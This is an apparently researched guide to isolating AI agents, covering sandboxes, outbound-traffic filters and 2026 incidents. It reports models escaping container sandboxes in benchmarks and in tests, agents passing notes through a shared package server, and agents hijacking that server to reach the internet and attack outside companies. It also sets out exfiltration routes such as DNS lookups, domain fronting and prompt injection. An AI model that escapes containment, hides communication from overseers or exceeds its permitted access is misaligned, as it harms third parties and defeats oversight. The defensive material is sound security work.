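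In March 2026, two Chinese cybersecurity bodies recommended running OpenClaw on dedicated devices, in VMs or in containers, CGTN (2026) reports. They advised ordinary users to keep it off everyday work computers and not to give it administrator rights. Chinese government agencies and state-owned companies had already begun warning staff not to install it on office devices, according to Invezz's *China warns state staff over OpenClaw AI agent security risks* (2026), which cites Reuters. Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, put more emphasis on identity and wants agents to have their own accounts instead of reusing a person's, along with lasting logs of what they do, as quoted in The Online Citizen's *Singapore warns against unrestricted use of OpenClaw AI agents on sensitive systems* (2026).

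The agent needs both a separate computer and a separate account, because it could still reach the employee's usual mail and files if she signed in to them on the separate computer, or if it ran on a laptop where she was already logged in. Another risk is theft from the agent's own files. ThaiCERT's *OpenClaw* cites Hudson Rock research that found infostealers can take OpenClaw's settings and keys from an infected machine.

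These recommendations rest on expert judgement about how the agent works. Nobody has published a comparison of breach rates between separate machines and everyday ones. But the reasoning is sound, and it applies to any personal agent that runs for long periods, reads messages from strangers and installs add-ons.

A ban on OpenClaw is as easy to get around as a ban on AI browsers. In *Ready For OpenClaw To Pry Into Your Environment And Grip Your Data*, Forrester expects staff to try such tools regardless and advises companies to state clearly whether people may run them with work identities. *Safer defaults for enterprise OpenClaw deployments* describes how the software company UiPath made the safer option easy. Its employees start a ready-made VM with one command, and the VM continuously sends its logs to the company.

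### Personal devices

Many people read work mail on their own phone or open work documents on a home computer. If they enrol the device, their employer may be able to see which programs are installed, change its settings and, in some set-ups, erase it. People are reasonably reluctant to allow this, especially if others in the household use the same computer.

The objection is stronger with agents because their logs can reveal so much. OpenAI records its own staff's Codex prompts to help investigate alerts, but it advises customers to leave prompt logging off unless company policy explicitly allows storing the contents. On a personal laptop, a prompt log could capture an employee's questions about her health or her search for another job.

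Some protections are less intrusive than full device management. DBSC also works for personal Google accounts, uses a different key for each session and doesn't give websites an identifier for the device. Entra Diff shows that Microsoft's Token Protection accepts personal Windows computers that are registered with the employer. Registration generally gives the employer far less control than full management does. On Android phones, a work profile separates company apps and data from private ones, and the employer manages only the work side. None of these measures restricts an agent that someone installs on their own laptop.

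A company laptop is the simplest option for anyone who runs agents on company code, because the employer can manage and log it without intruding on the employee's private life. If employees have to use their own computers, a remote workspace keeps the code and keys off those machines, though malware on them could still copy the screen or use an open session. If neither is possible, the employer can let unmanaged devices open a few low-risk services but block them from code repositories and administrative consoles. It should also tell staff not to connect personal agents to work accounts, since it couldn't check what those agents read.

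## How is agent-written code kept apart from the machine that runs it?

The sandboxes in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor restrict commands, but the commands still run on the developer's own operating system. A company that runs agents on servers usually wants a stronger barrier, because one server may run tasks for many users at once and an escape from one task could expose the others.

The strength of the barrier depends largely on which kernel handles the agent's system calls. A kernel is the core of an operating system, and programs can open files or send data only through system calls to it. Code that takes over the kernel controls everything on the machine.

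### Four kinds of barrier

A container is a group of processes with its own view of files, the network and running programs. From inside it looks like a separate computer, but its system calls go straight to the host's kernel. Docker, the best-known software for running containers, blocks about 44 system calls by default, and an administrator can block more.

gVisor adds a second kernel, written as an ordinary program, between the container and the host. Engineers call it a user-space kernel because it runs without the real kernel's powers. It answers most system calls itself. METR's *Isolation Levels*, the documentation of a research group that evaluates AI models, explains that an attack written for the host's kernel runs into gVisor's imitation instead. The imitation can mislead testers, because some functions that an ordinary container locks appear open under gVisor, although using them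 never affects the host.

A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel. Amazon's cloud business developed Firecracker, a widely used program for running microVMs, and has used it in its services since 2018. *Study of Firecracker MicroVM* (2020) reports that Firecracker has about 50,000 lines of code, which leaves attackers relatively little to search for flaws. Firecracker still relies on KVM, the part of the host's Linux kernel that runs virtual machines.

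The last option is a dedicated physical host, a computer that does only the agent's work. An agent that breaks out of a container there still takes over the machine, but finds no other customer's data on it. A dedicated host is useful when the other barriers don't fit the task. For example, none of METR's hardened runtimes can give a sandbox access to a graphics processor, so tasks that need one run in ordinary containers. If such a task also runs untrusted code, METR recommends dedicated machines or other precautions, such as cutting off internet access.

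Most of the cost figures below come from Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*.

| Barrier | Code shared with the host | What would break it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The whole kernel | A flaw in the host's kernel or the container software | Low, with no figure given |
| gVisor | gVisor itself and the part of the kernel it uses | A flaw in gVisor, then one in what it can reach | None for pure calculation; simple system calls about 2 times slower; heavy opening and closing of files up to 10–200 times slower |
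| Firecracker microVM | KVM and Firecracker's device code | A flaw in either | Starts in about 125 milliseconds; under 5 MiB of extra memory |
| Dedicated host | None with other workloads, though it may share a network and management systems | A flaw in those shared systems | No slowdown from virtualisation, but the hardware may sit idle |

The order of strength is approximate. Anthropic rates both gVisor and virtual machines "excellent" when set up correctly, and points out that a virtual machine is only as secure as its hypervisor (the software that runs it) and its simulated devices.

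How much gVisor slows an agent down depends heavily on the work. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a paper on healthcare agents, reports an extra 2 to 5 milliseconds per connection and 20–40% overhead on sequential file reads. Its agents waited 500 to 3,000 milliseconds for each model response, so nobody would notice the added delay. A developer would probably notice the slowdown when an agent builds a large project from thousands of small files.

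Firecracker's 125-millisecond startup time is also a best case. *Benchmarking, Analysis, and Optimization of Serverless Function Snapshots* (2021) measured startup times of 700 to 1,300 milliseconds with the software that companies use to manage such machines, partly because that software has to attach another disk first. A one-second delay matters little in a long coding task, but it is significant if every short command gets a new machine. *Sandlock* (2026) raises a similar objection to using containers for Python calls that last 50 milliseconds.

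### One command from request to result

Suppose the developer's agent works in a microVM on a company server and needs to run the project's tests. The model produces a short text that names a tool and gives the command. This text does nothing until a program called the harness acts on it.

Inspect, an open-source testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), keeps the harness outside the sandbox. AISI's *Sandboxing* explains that tool calls run in the main process, which sends risky work, such as shell commands, into the isolated environment. If the sandbox is a microVM, its own kernel handles a program's requests to open the project's files, whereas in an ordinary container the host's kernel would handle them.

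When the tests finish, the harness adds their output to the text the model reads. The output shows that two tests failed, and the model responds with another command.

The agent's code can influence the output returned to the harness, so the harness has to treat that output as untrusted. AISI wrote in *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* (August 2025) that it expected sandboxed agents might one day try to attack Inspect's own code through this output, and that it was considering defences.

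If an agent's harness runs inside the sandbox, the agent stops working when the sandbox fails to start. Claude Cowork originally had this problem because it ran everything in a virtual machine on the user's computer. Anthropic moved the harness out and left code execution inside, so that Claude could at least help the user fix the virtual machine. Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal because the virtual machine still limits the files and network that the code can reach.

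Some commands run outside the sandbox. Model providers offer web search and code execution on their own servers, where the customer's network rules do not apply. METR advises treating an agent with these tools as having network access. It also rejects Inspect's "local" option, which gives commands access to the harness's files and credentials.

### How mounts, keys and sockets undo the isolation

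An agent needs a project to work on, so every useful sandbox has openings. One is a mount, which makes a folder on the host visible inside the sandbox and lets the agent either read it only or change it too. Even read-only access can cause a leak, since code folders often contain passwords or access keys. Anthropic suggests copying in only the source files the agent needs. A link inside a permitted folder may also point to a file elsewhere on the host, so the product must follow the link before deciding whether to allow access.

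In July 2026, researchers at the company Accomplish AI showed that Claude Cowork's agent could escape its virtual machine on Macs through a writable mount. Anthropic had described the machine as having access only to the folder the user selected and a settings folder. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* reports that the machine also shared the Mac's file system through a mount intended only for the virtual machine's administrator account. The agent could use a flaw in the virtual machine's Linux kernel to gain that account, and then access anything the Mac's user could, without having to break the hypervisor.

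The researchers estimated that the problem had exposed about 500,000 users. SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability* reports that Linux fixed the flaw in mid-June, more than a month before the disclosure, although its title calls the flaw a zero-day, a term for flaws that have no fix yet. Anthropic has reportedly made cloud execution the default. The Next Web describes the issue as addressed, but SC Media UK reported that people who run Cowork locally remained exposed.

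Keys stored in the sandbox are another security risk, however strong the barrier is. Anthropic keeps Cowork users' credentials outside the virtual machine and gives each session a token with fewer rights, which can be revoked without affecting the user's own login.

An agent may learn a lot about the organization running it, even from a sandbox that contains no useful keys. AISI ran OpenClaw in a sandbox whose only network connections were internal proxies to language models, and asked it to explore. The agent identified the institute, worked out the operator's full name, mapped part of the institute's cloud systems and reconstructed a timeline of its research. Some of the clues were names in network settings and security certificates.

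The most dangerous opening in a container is probably a control socket, which lets programs send commands to the host's container software. A developer might mount Docker's socket in an agent's container so that the agent can build and start other containers. Docker runs those commands with its own permissions on the host, so the agent may be able to start a container with access to the whole machine.

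*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 OpenAI test in which the company's o1 model found that the test machine exposed Docker's controls by mistake. The model used them to start containers and read protected files. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes a safer arrangement, in which each agent has its own microVM and a separate copy of Docker's engine.

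"Privileged" mode can do similar damage. Someone may turn it on to give the agent one extra right, often so it can run a second sandbox inside the first. shayon.dev's *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* explains that the mode also removes the system-call filter and the limits on devices, so the sandbox can end up weaker than an ordinary container. Granting only the missing right or choosing another kind of sandbox is better.

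### How often do models break out?

The best published figures come from SandboxEscapeBench, which researchers at AISI and the University of Oxford released in March 2026. Each of its 18 tasks puts a model in a container that has a planted weakness and runs inside a virtual machine. The model is told to escape but not which weakness is present. It succeeds if it reads a secret file on the virtual machine.

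Eight tasks contain a configuration mistake, such as excessive privileges, an exposed Docker socket or a writable host folder. The other ten use old software with flaws that became public between 2016 and 2024. No task uses an undisclosed flaw.

Each model had five attempts at each task. The first five rates below are from the paper. The others follow from its counts of failed attempts, assuming each model made all 90 attempts.

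| Model | Limit per attempt (tokens) | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 million | 18% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.5 million | 16% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | about 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | about 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | about 66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | about 64% |

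A token is a piece of text, often part of a word, and a higher token limit lets the model work for longer. Success rose with the limit, so some of the gap between the two groups comes from the extra time. The paper also gives a second figure for Opus 4.5, 56%, without explaining why the two figures differ.

The largest models reliably escaped the containers in the six easiest tasks, which all involve configuration mistakes. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of attempts at tasks of middle difficulty, but never at the two hardest levels. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* reported in March that no model had solved the hardest scenarios, but Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April, escaped at least once in every task. The sandbox crashed in all 14 of Mythos Preview's failed attempts, so the model might otherwise have escaped even more often.

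Many of the original attempts cost about a dollar, so an attacker could afford to try repeatedly.

These percentages don't predict how often an agent would escape during ordinary coding work, because the testers told the models to break out, planted a weakness each time and had nobody watching for intruders. A crash in a real system would also attract attention. The tests measured escapes from containers and excluded hypervisor flaws, so they provide little evidence about gVisor or microVMs.

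The tests show that a capable model will probably find a careless setting or a missing security update. The testers also made mistakes. During development, Marchand and colleagues found that models had taken four routes nobody had planned, two of which used the outer virtual machine's well-known default login details.

Careful configuration removes the first kind of weakness and installing updates promptly removes the second, but neither protects against a flaw that nobody has reported. AI models can find unreported flaws too. According to iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face*, agents in OpenAI's July incident discovered an unknown flaw in a package server and also escaped from a container through a kernel flaw that was probably recent. The main protection against such flaws is a second barrier, because an attacker then needs another flaw to get through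 it.

### The UK AI Security Institute's guidance

AISI's guidance is for people who test AI agents, but it also suits anyone deciding where to run an agent's code. It classifies isolation along three axes. The tooling axis covers which tools the model gets and whether it can run code. The host axis covers how hard it is to escape from the sandbox to the machine that runs it. The network axis covers which other systems the sandbox can reach.

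Considering tool restrictions, network access and host isolation separately avoids putting protection in the wrong place. A model that only answers questions from a fixed set of documents may not need to run code, so restricting its tools is enough. An agent that must download packages to repair a program needs some network access, but it can still be strongly isolated from the host.

The toolkit offers a choice of environments:

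- **Docker Compose** runs one or more containers and is the simplest way to start.
- **Kubernetes**, which manages containers across many machines, suits larger or more complex tests.
- **Proxmox** runs full virtual machines, for high-risk tests.

At AISI, the technical lead and the person responsible for the risk choose the containment case by case. In 2025 AISI worried mainly that agents would damage infrastructure by accident, though it was also running tests in which agents deliberately tried to escape. Its Engineering Playbook, released in June 2026, keeps the principle of "matching containment to the risk of the work".

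The 2026 measurements make Docker alone harder to recommend. Marchand and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, advise developers to treat plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default. They cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends at least a hypervisor, with a container inside it to remove unnecessary privileges. Docker is still reasonable for a quick test with harmless data, particularly if the containers run inside a virtual machine.

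METR builds on Inspect and uses a similar approach with two levels. The "standard" level usually means an ordinary container. At the "strict" level, the sandbox runs without special privileges on gVisor or a microVM, and can reach only the network destinations that the person running the test has listed. If the system can't provide one of these protections, it won't start the test.

### What deleting a sandbox removes

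The operator deletes a short-lived sandbox after one task or session. Anthropic's chat service, claude.ai, runs code in a gVisor container whose files last for a single session. If a hostile web page gets the agent to install a hidden program, the program is gone before the next session begins.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), which describes a security design for agents on Kubernetes, recommends a new sandbox for every session. A sandbox reused by different users can carry harmful changes or private data from one user to the next.

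Deletion can't recall data that the agent has already sent, cancel a stolen key or undo changes in other systems.

Creating a new sandbox for every task also adds a start-up delay each time. *Tracekit Box* (2026) gives each job its own Firecracker virtual machine because its designers consider this the strongest barrier that still starts fast enough. Kubernetes' Agent Sandbox project keeps a pool of sandboxes ready. *Readie* (2026) starts from saved copies of memory in which common software libraries are already loaded. This shortened both start-up and total running time in a test with 15,000 scripts, but Readie isolates code only as well as a container does. *Nanvix* (2026) describes an experimental operating system for virtual machines that starts roughly a hundred times faster than systems that boot Linux from scratch.

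A harmful change to a saved copy or disk image reappears in every sandbox later made from it. NVD's *CVE-2026-7574 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a weakness in several versions of Claude Cowork that allowed this. Before starting the virtual machine, the program checked that the disk image existed and had the right version label, but not whether anyone had altered its contents. An attacker who could already run code in the user's account could change the image and control every later session. Checking the whole image against a trusted fingerprint before each start would reveal the change.

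Shared package caches, which store downloaded software so that each sandbox doesn't have to fetch it again, can also carry information between sandboxes. iximiuz Labs reports that OpenAI's agents used one to leave notes for other agents. An operator can prevent this by letting sandboxes read from the cache but not write to it, or by giving each user a separate cache. The server that fills the cache also needs to be secured, since requests to it can have effects even when the files are read-only.

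Mounted project folders and storage volumes persist too, usually on purpose, so that the developer still has her repaired test after the sandbox is gone. But a hostile instruction saved in the project, or in the agent's long-term memory, comes back whenever the agent loads it. Anthropic expects this problem to grow as agents keep more information between sessions.

Anthropic describes using an overlay for work that someone will review. The overlay holds the agent's changes separately from the original files, so the developer can inspect the changes before applying or discarding them. For example, she might keep a repaired test and discard an unexplained change to the build settings.

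Deletion also destroys evidence of what the agent did, so the operator needs to copy the logs elsewhere first. METR sends the system logs from its microVM servers to separate storage, where they remain after the servers are gone.

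## How is outbound traffic restricted, and what can still get through?

Deleting a sandbox doesn't bring back data that the agent has already sent, so an operator has to stop data before it leaves. A filter can act at several stages of a connection, and different information is available to it at each stage.

### One request, stage by stage

Suppose the developer's agent runs in a cloud sandbox and installs a package from npm, the main registry of ready-made JavaScript code. The installer has to fetch a file from `registry.npmjs.org`.

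To connect to a server by name, a program first looks up the server's numerical address. It sends the name to a resolver, a server that finds the address through the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names. A filter on the resolver can block lookups of any name that isn't on the allowlist, but it receives only the requested name. A program that already has an address can skip the lookup, so this filter can't enforce an allowlist by itself.

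The installer then connects to the address. A firewall can compare the address with a list of permitted ranges, such as `10.0.0.0/8`, which covers every address beginning with 10. This works for any kind of traffic, including database connections. But many websites share hosting, and Vercel points out that a handful of addresses can serve thousands of domains. A firewall that allows traffic to one site's address also allows traffic to every other site at that address. Addresses also change, so OpenAI advises anyone who builds an address list from domain names to refresh it regularly.

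Next, the installer and the server set up encryption with TLS, the protocol behind "https". The installer's first message includes the name of the site it is contacting, so that a server hosting many sites can present the right certificate. This field, called Server Name Indication (SNI), is normally unencrypted, so a filter can read it and drop the connection before the installer sends its request. Vercel chose this method for its sandboxes because the usual alternative, an HTTP proxy, breaks programs that use other protocols, such as the databases Redis and Postgres.

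An SNI filter relies on the site name that the program supplies. The encrypted request names the site again in its Host field, and the two names can differ. If a shared hosting service accepts the mismatch, a connection that appears to go to an allowed site can reach a different one on the same infrastructure. Engineers call this domain fronting. According to Vercel's *Sandbox firewall*, many hosting providers reject such requests, but Vercel's firewall does not prevent them by default.

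Finally, the installer sends the HTTP request, which contains a method (such as GET to fetch something or POST to submit something), a path, headers and possibly a body. To read these, a proxy has to accept the encrypted connection itself and open a second one to the real server. It can then check everything the server would receive.

A proxy can decrypt traffic only from programs that trust its certificate, and some programs in the sandbox don't by default. E2B, which rents out sandboxes for agents, warns that Node.js and Python's Requests library may reject its certificate until someone configures them. The proxy also becomes a valuable target because it handles private traffic in readable form. Even if it inspects all the decrypted traffic, it may still miss a password that the code has encrypted or split into pieces.

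### Blocking everything else

A default-deny rule works only if it covers every route out of the sandbox and programs can't ignore it. In Wiesen's first version of the Codex sandbox for Windows, programs could ignore it. Vercel redirects all outbound TCP connections and name lookups through a firewall on the host machine, where code inside the sandbox can't change it. Agents do look for other routes. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions* that a research model did so after its proxy failed.

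Administrators can also undo their own rules by accident. Vercel's firewall applies domain rules and address rules independently, so if someone allows all addresses to get a database connection working, the domain list no longer restricts anything. When one rule allows a destination and another denies it, Codex blocks the connection, but E2B permits it.

An empty allowlist should block all outbound traffic, as it does in Vercel Sandbox. Anthropic's sandbox software once failed to enforce its network limits when the policy listed no domains. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* lists version 0.0.16 as the fix. A separate flaw in Claude Code let the filter and the networking software interpret the same hostname differently, so a name that appeared to belong to an allowed domain could direct traffic elsewhere. Aonan Guan, the researcher who found it,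 reported that it affected versions 2.0.24 to 2.1.89, according to VPNCentral's *Claude Code sandbox bypass could expose credentials and source code*.

An operator should test the rules by trying to reach a forbidden site from inside the sandbox. In E2B, a blocked connection may look open because the firewall has to accept a connection before it can decide whether to allow it. The operator therefore has to check whether the site replies.

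### Keys that the code never holds

A decrypting proxy can also add keys to outbound requests, which lets the keys stay outside the sandbox, as Anthropic recommends. Vercel and E2B offer this, and Claude Code has a similar "mask" option that shows commands a placeholder instead of the real key. An attacker could still misuse the key through the agent. If PocketOS's access token had been stored in a proxy, the agent would not have found it on the disk, but any agent whose requests the proxy added it to could still have deleted the database. The key therefore needs narrow permissions, and the proxy can restrict its use further by adding it only to requests with a certain method and path.

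In Vercel's firewall, a request that doesn't meet these conditions still goes to the allowed domain, but without the key. To block it, the administrator has to add a final rule that refuses everything the earlier rules didn't handle. Wide domain patterns are also risky. E2B accepts a rule that adds a key for `*.com`, and would then send the key to every matching site the sandbox contacts over TLS, which could include an attacker's.

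Codex's cloud version has a simpler control that limits all requests to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, the methods intended for reading. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes an attack this would stop, in which a hidden instruction in a bug report makes the agent POST the developer's latest commit message to an outside server. But a GET request can also carry data in its URL, so a method limit is weak protection if the agent can contact any site.

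### A worked allowlist

The policy below, in Vercel's format, is for an agent that needs a model API, the npm registry and one GitHub repository. The model provider and company are invented. The words in capitals are placeholders for real keys, which stay outside the sandbox.

```json
{
  "allow": {
    "api.model.example": [
      {
        "match": {
          "path": { "exact": "/v1/messages" },
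          "method": ["POST"]
        },
        "transform": [{ "headers": {
          "Host": "api.model.example",
          "x-api-key": "MODEL_KEY"
        } }]
      },
      { "response": { "statusCode": 403 } }
    ],
    "registry.npmjs.org": [
      {
        "match": { "method": ["GET", "HEAD"] },
        "transform": [{ "headers": {
          "Host": "registry.npmjs.org"
        } }]
      },
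      { "response": { "statusCode": 403 } }
    ],
    "github.com": [
      {
        "match": {
          "path": { "startsWith": "/example-co/shop.git/" }
        },
        "transform": [{ "headers": {
          "Host": "github.com",
          "Authorization": "Basic GITHUB_KEY"
        } }]
      },
      { "response": { "statusCode": 403 } }
    ]
  }
}
```

The firewall blocks every unlisted domain. For each listed domain, it accepts one kind of request and answers anything else with HTTP 403 (Forbidden). The "Host" lines prevent domain fronting by overwriting whatever site name the code put inside the encrypted request.

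For each destination, the administrator should ask whether the agent can write data there and who could then read it.

The agent can send data out through the model API, because it has to send the model its prompts. The provider receives them, and the account's owner might too. A hostile instruction could include the attacker's API key, so that the agent sends data from the sandbox to the attacker's account with the same provider. The policy makes this harder by replacing the key with the company's. It also permits only one function of the API, so the agent can't use others, such as file storage.

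Installing a package only requires reading from the npm registry, but anyone with an npm account can also publish to it. Formal's *Sandboxing agentic coding tools is a networking problem* names npm packages as a way to smuggle out credentials. Publishing uses the PUT method, which this policy blocks. The agent could still hide a little data in the names of the packages it requests, though the attacker would need some way to see those requests. The policy also breaks npm's security audit, which sends the list of installed packages by POST.

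GitHub is the hardest of these hosts to restrict. Git uses POST for both downloading and uploading code, so limiting HTTP methods can't block uploads without also blocking downloads. The path rule confines the agent to one repository, and its trailing slash excludes repositories whose names begin the same way. The agent can still upload to the allowed repository, and if that repository is public, anyone can read what it uploads.

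A path rule also can't check which branch the agent is changing, because the branch name is in the request body. That check requires a proxy that can parse Git requests, such as the one in Anthropic's web version of Claude Code. If the agent only needs to read the code, the administrator can allow only the two paths Git uses for downloading and have a person or another program upload the finished work.

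Many allowlists contain only domain names. An entry for `github.com` covers the company's repository and any repository that an attacker creates in a few minutes, and a filter that checks only the server name can't distinguish them. Anthropic and Docker warn that allowing all of GitHub can let data out, and neither company's standard filter inspects the content of encrypted requests.

An attacker may also take over a permitted server, as OpenAI's agents did with an internal package server in July. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) argues that an agent that compromises an allowlisted server can reach whatever that server can reach. GitLab recommends treating any internal service that untrusted code can contact as if it faced the internet. A package server, for example, should refuse administrative requests from sandboxes and connect only to the registries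 it serves.

### The October 2026 flaw in Vercel Sandbox

On 12 October 2026 AIR, an AI security startup, disclosed a way around the network filter in Vercel Sandbox. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that code in the sandbox could exploit how an approved server handles digital certificates to make that server contact an unapproved one and pass data to it. The sandbox connected only to the approved server, so its firewall detected no violation. This transitive path is unusual because the approved server doesn't need a function for storing or forwarding data.

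AIR's co-founder Niv Hoffman said that Vercel had asked for time because it was unclear how to fix the flaw. Vercel did not immediately respond to Smalley's request for comment. Hoffman's team had found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in an attack, but could not rule it out. The flaw seemed to have existed for a long time.

Shortly before, Vercel (2026) had offered researchers up to $1 million in total for breaking out of its sandboxes between 18 August and 1 September. The challenge explicitly included attacks that defeated only the firewall. If Hoffman is right about the flaw's age, it was there throughout the challenge, and either nobody reported it or Vercel had not fixed it six weeks later.

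A customer's risk depends on whether any server on its allowlist handles certificates this way, which the customer may be unable to check. A decrypting proxy should help in principle, because it opens its own connection to the server and need not pass on a certificate from the sandbox. Vercel's firewall decrypts traffic only for domains that have extra rules, which is another reason to write such rules for every domain on a short allowlist. Customers would still need to test whether this works, and other products that filter by server name may have the same weakness.

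### Name lookups and metadata services

Some sandboxes block web traffic but allow DNS lookups. A resolver without a stored answer for a name forwards the lookup to the server responsible for that domain. Code in the sandbox can therefore put data into names under a domain and look them up, and the domain's owner can read the data from those lookups. The data gets out even though the sandbox never connects to the owner's server.

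In March 2026 the security company BeyondTrust reported this problem in Bedrock AgentCore, Amazon's service for running agents. Its "Sandbox" network mode allowed DNS lookups, though the name suggests a closed network. VPNCentral's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore sandbox bypass allows covert DNS C2 and data exfiltration* advises customers not to treat that mode as a complete block on outgoing traffic.

Other products have narrower versions of the same gap. In Vercel Sandbox, a policy that allows address ranges but no domains lets code look up any domain name. In E2B, once the allowlist contains a domain name, code can send any traffic to Google's public resolver, not just lookups, even if the resolver's address is on the deny list. The operator can substitute its own resolver or allow none, but with none, someone has to enter the permitted names in a file inside the sandbox so that programs can still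 find them.

The cloud provider's metadata service is also easy to overlook. It gives programs on a cloud machine details about that machine, usually at the address 169.254.169.254. These details may include temporary keys to the company's cloud account. Requests to the service never cross the internet, so a firewall at the edge of the company's network can't block them. According to VPNCentral, Sonrai Security reported in September 2025 that code in AgentCore's sandboxes could obtain such keys. The operator should block access to the address from inside the sandbox and give the machine an identity with few permissions, in case the block fails.

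An allowed domain name can lead to an internal address, because whoever controls the domain decides where it points. When Codex's network proxy is on, it refuses names that resolve to local or private addresses, even those on the allowlist. OpenAI cautions that this check reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it, because the DNS answer can change between the check and the connection. It recommends adding a firewall below the proxy where hostile DNS is a concern. Putting the sandbox on a separate network would also reduce the number of internal services it can reach.

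Some of an agent's tools bypass the sandbox's filter. In Claude Code, the list of allowed domains for shell commands doesn't apply to the tool that fetches web pages. Codex's search tool works even when commands have no network access. By default it returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains and doesn't contact the live sites, but it switches to live results when Codex runs with full access.

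### What the products allow by default

These are the defaults that each maker's documentation described in 2026. They change often, so an administrator should check the current version.

| Product | Outbound access by default | As of |
|---|---|---|
| Vercel Sandbox | Open | September |
| E2B | Open | November |
| Cursor's cloud agents | Open | April |
| Codex on the user's computer | Off | June |
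| Codex cloud | Open during set-up, then off | September |
| Claude Code on the user's computer | No network filter, because the sandbox is off; with the sandbox on, each new site needs approval | October |
| Claude Code in the cloud | Package registries and other listed domains | July |

Vercel and E2B sell general-purpose sandboxes and can't know what their customers' products need to reach, so a company that builds an agent on either service has to write its own restrictions. Cloudflare (2026) takes a similar approach. Once a customer sets a list of allowed hosts, its sandboxes block all others by default. OpenAI and Anthropic know that their cloud products will mostly build and test software, so they can start with tighter limits. Cursor also knows this about its cloud agents but leaves their access open unless the customer restricts it.

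Users may soon loosen a closed default. A Codex user who needs packages can choose "Common dependencies", a ready-made list of about 70 domains. The list saves a lot of work, but it includes all of GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket. Anthropic calls the default network access level in its cloud environments "Trusted", but a registry run by a trustworthy business can still let strangers publish on it.

Packages can run code as they install, so a malicious one could steal the environment's secret keys during Codex's open set-up phase, before Codex removes them. It is safer to keep keys out of this phase unless the installation needs them, and to give the installation its own short allowlist.

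### Broken tasks and list upkeep

A strict allowlist will sometimes stop legitimate work. An npm package may download a component from another site during installation, and the developer finds out when the installation fails. OpenAI acknowledges that finding the right domains might take "some trial and error".

The failures can also weaken security. A developer who has been asked several times in one afternoon to let Claude Code retry a blocked command outside its sandbox will probably approve the next request. That command then runs with no network filter, which is worse than having one unnecessary site on the allowlist. Administrators who turn off these retries need to give developers a quick way to request new allowlist entries.

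The easiest way to build a usable list of allowed destinations is to observe what the agent contacts. The operator runs a range of typical tasks in a sandbox that holds test data and no valuable keys, allows all traffic and logs the destinations. Someone then reviews the log to decide which destinations the work requires, as some will be unnecessary. For example, Formal describes a ready-made container for Claude Code whose firewall allows npm, GitHub and Anthropic's API, but also services for error reports and for switching product features on and off. A company may be able to remove those services without affecting the agent's work.

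Once the operator starts blocking every site that isn't on the allowlist, the log of refused connections shows what the test tasks missed. Rare jobs, such as a yearly certificate renewal, may take months to appear. A person should review each refusal before adding the site, because a hijacked agent or a malicious package also produces refused connections. If the system added sites automatically, an attacker could get one onto the allowlist by attempting to connect to it.

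The allowlist can be shorter if access changes during the task. In one of Vercel's examples, the sandbox starts with an open network to install packages and fetch data, then allows only the model API while the agent works. It briefly opens access to a storage service to upload the results, then closes all access. Cloudflare's sandboxes can also change their rules without restarting.

However, each rule change can introduce a mistake. An E2B update replaces the existing rules rather than adding to them, so an administrator who sends only the new entry deletes the rest. If the update leaves out a custom list of resolvers, E2B goes back to allowing Google's.

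For an agent that handles confidential data, an allowlist that is slightly too short is usually better than one that is slightly too long. A missing entry causes a visible failure that someone can often fix in minutes. An unnecessary entry causes no trouble until someone uses it to take data out, so nobody has a reason to remove it. If an agent researches open questions on the web, nobody can list in advance the sites it will need. It is more practical to give that agent broad web access and keep private data and valuable keys out of its sandbox.

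## What happened when agents under test reached the real internet?

In July 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each found that AI agents they were testing had acted against real companies or people. All three were running cybersecurity evaluations, which measure how well a model can break into computer systems. In a typical test, the agent attacks a simulated target and tries to retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. Developers use the results to decide what safeguards a model needs.

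To measure a model's full ability, the testers switched off or reduced protections that customers' versions normally have. OpenAI's models ran without the company's filters for dangerous hacking activity, usual standing instructions or automatic review of risky actions. Anthropic's models kept their safety training but lacked the usual misuse classifiers and monitoring. AISI disabled the developers' cyber classifiers. Preventing harm therefore depended on the test environment and the model's own tendency to avoid harmful actions.

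The environments had different boundaries, and the agents got past them in different ways:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended boundary | No direct internet access; software packages came through an internal server | No internet access | Open internet, but no access to AISI's other systems |
| What went wrong | Agents exploited unknown flaws in the package server and used it as a relay | A partner's environment was online by mistake | Agents used the permitted connection against outsiders |
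| Most serious result | Agents took over parts of Hugging Face's production systems | Agents copied a company's user data and deleted records | An agent tried and failed to plant malicious code in a public project |

### OpenAI's package server

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to turn a given software flaw into a working attack. Each agent had its own container and was supposed to work alone. Agents could install software through Artifactory, a JFrog package server hosted by OpenAI. Artifactory fetched packages from the internet, which the agents couldn't reach directly. Many of the agents used the same Artifactory login.

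This arrangement had failed before the July incident, according to OpenAI's technical report. In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another on the server, and by 26 May some had used a flaw in it to reach the internet. In late June, agents under test gained administrator rights through another flaw, and their activity brought the server down on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt the server, removed the shared login and blocked the route to administrator rights. It resumed testing on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

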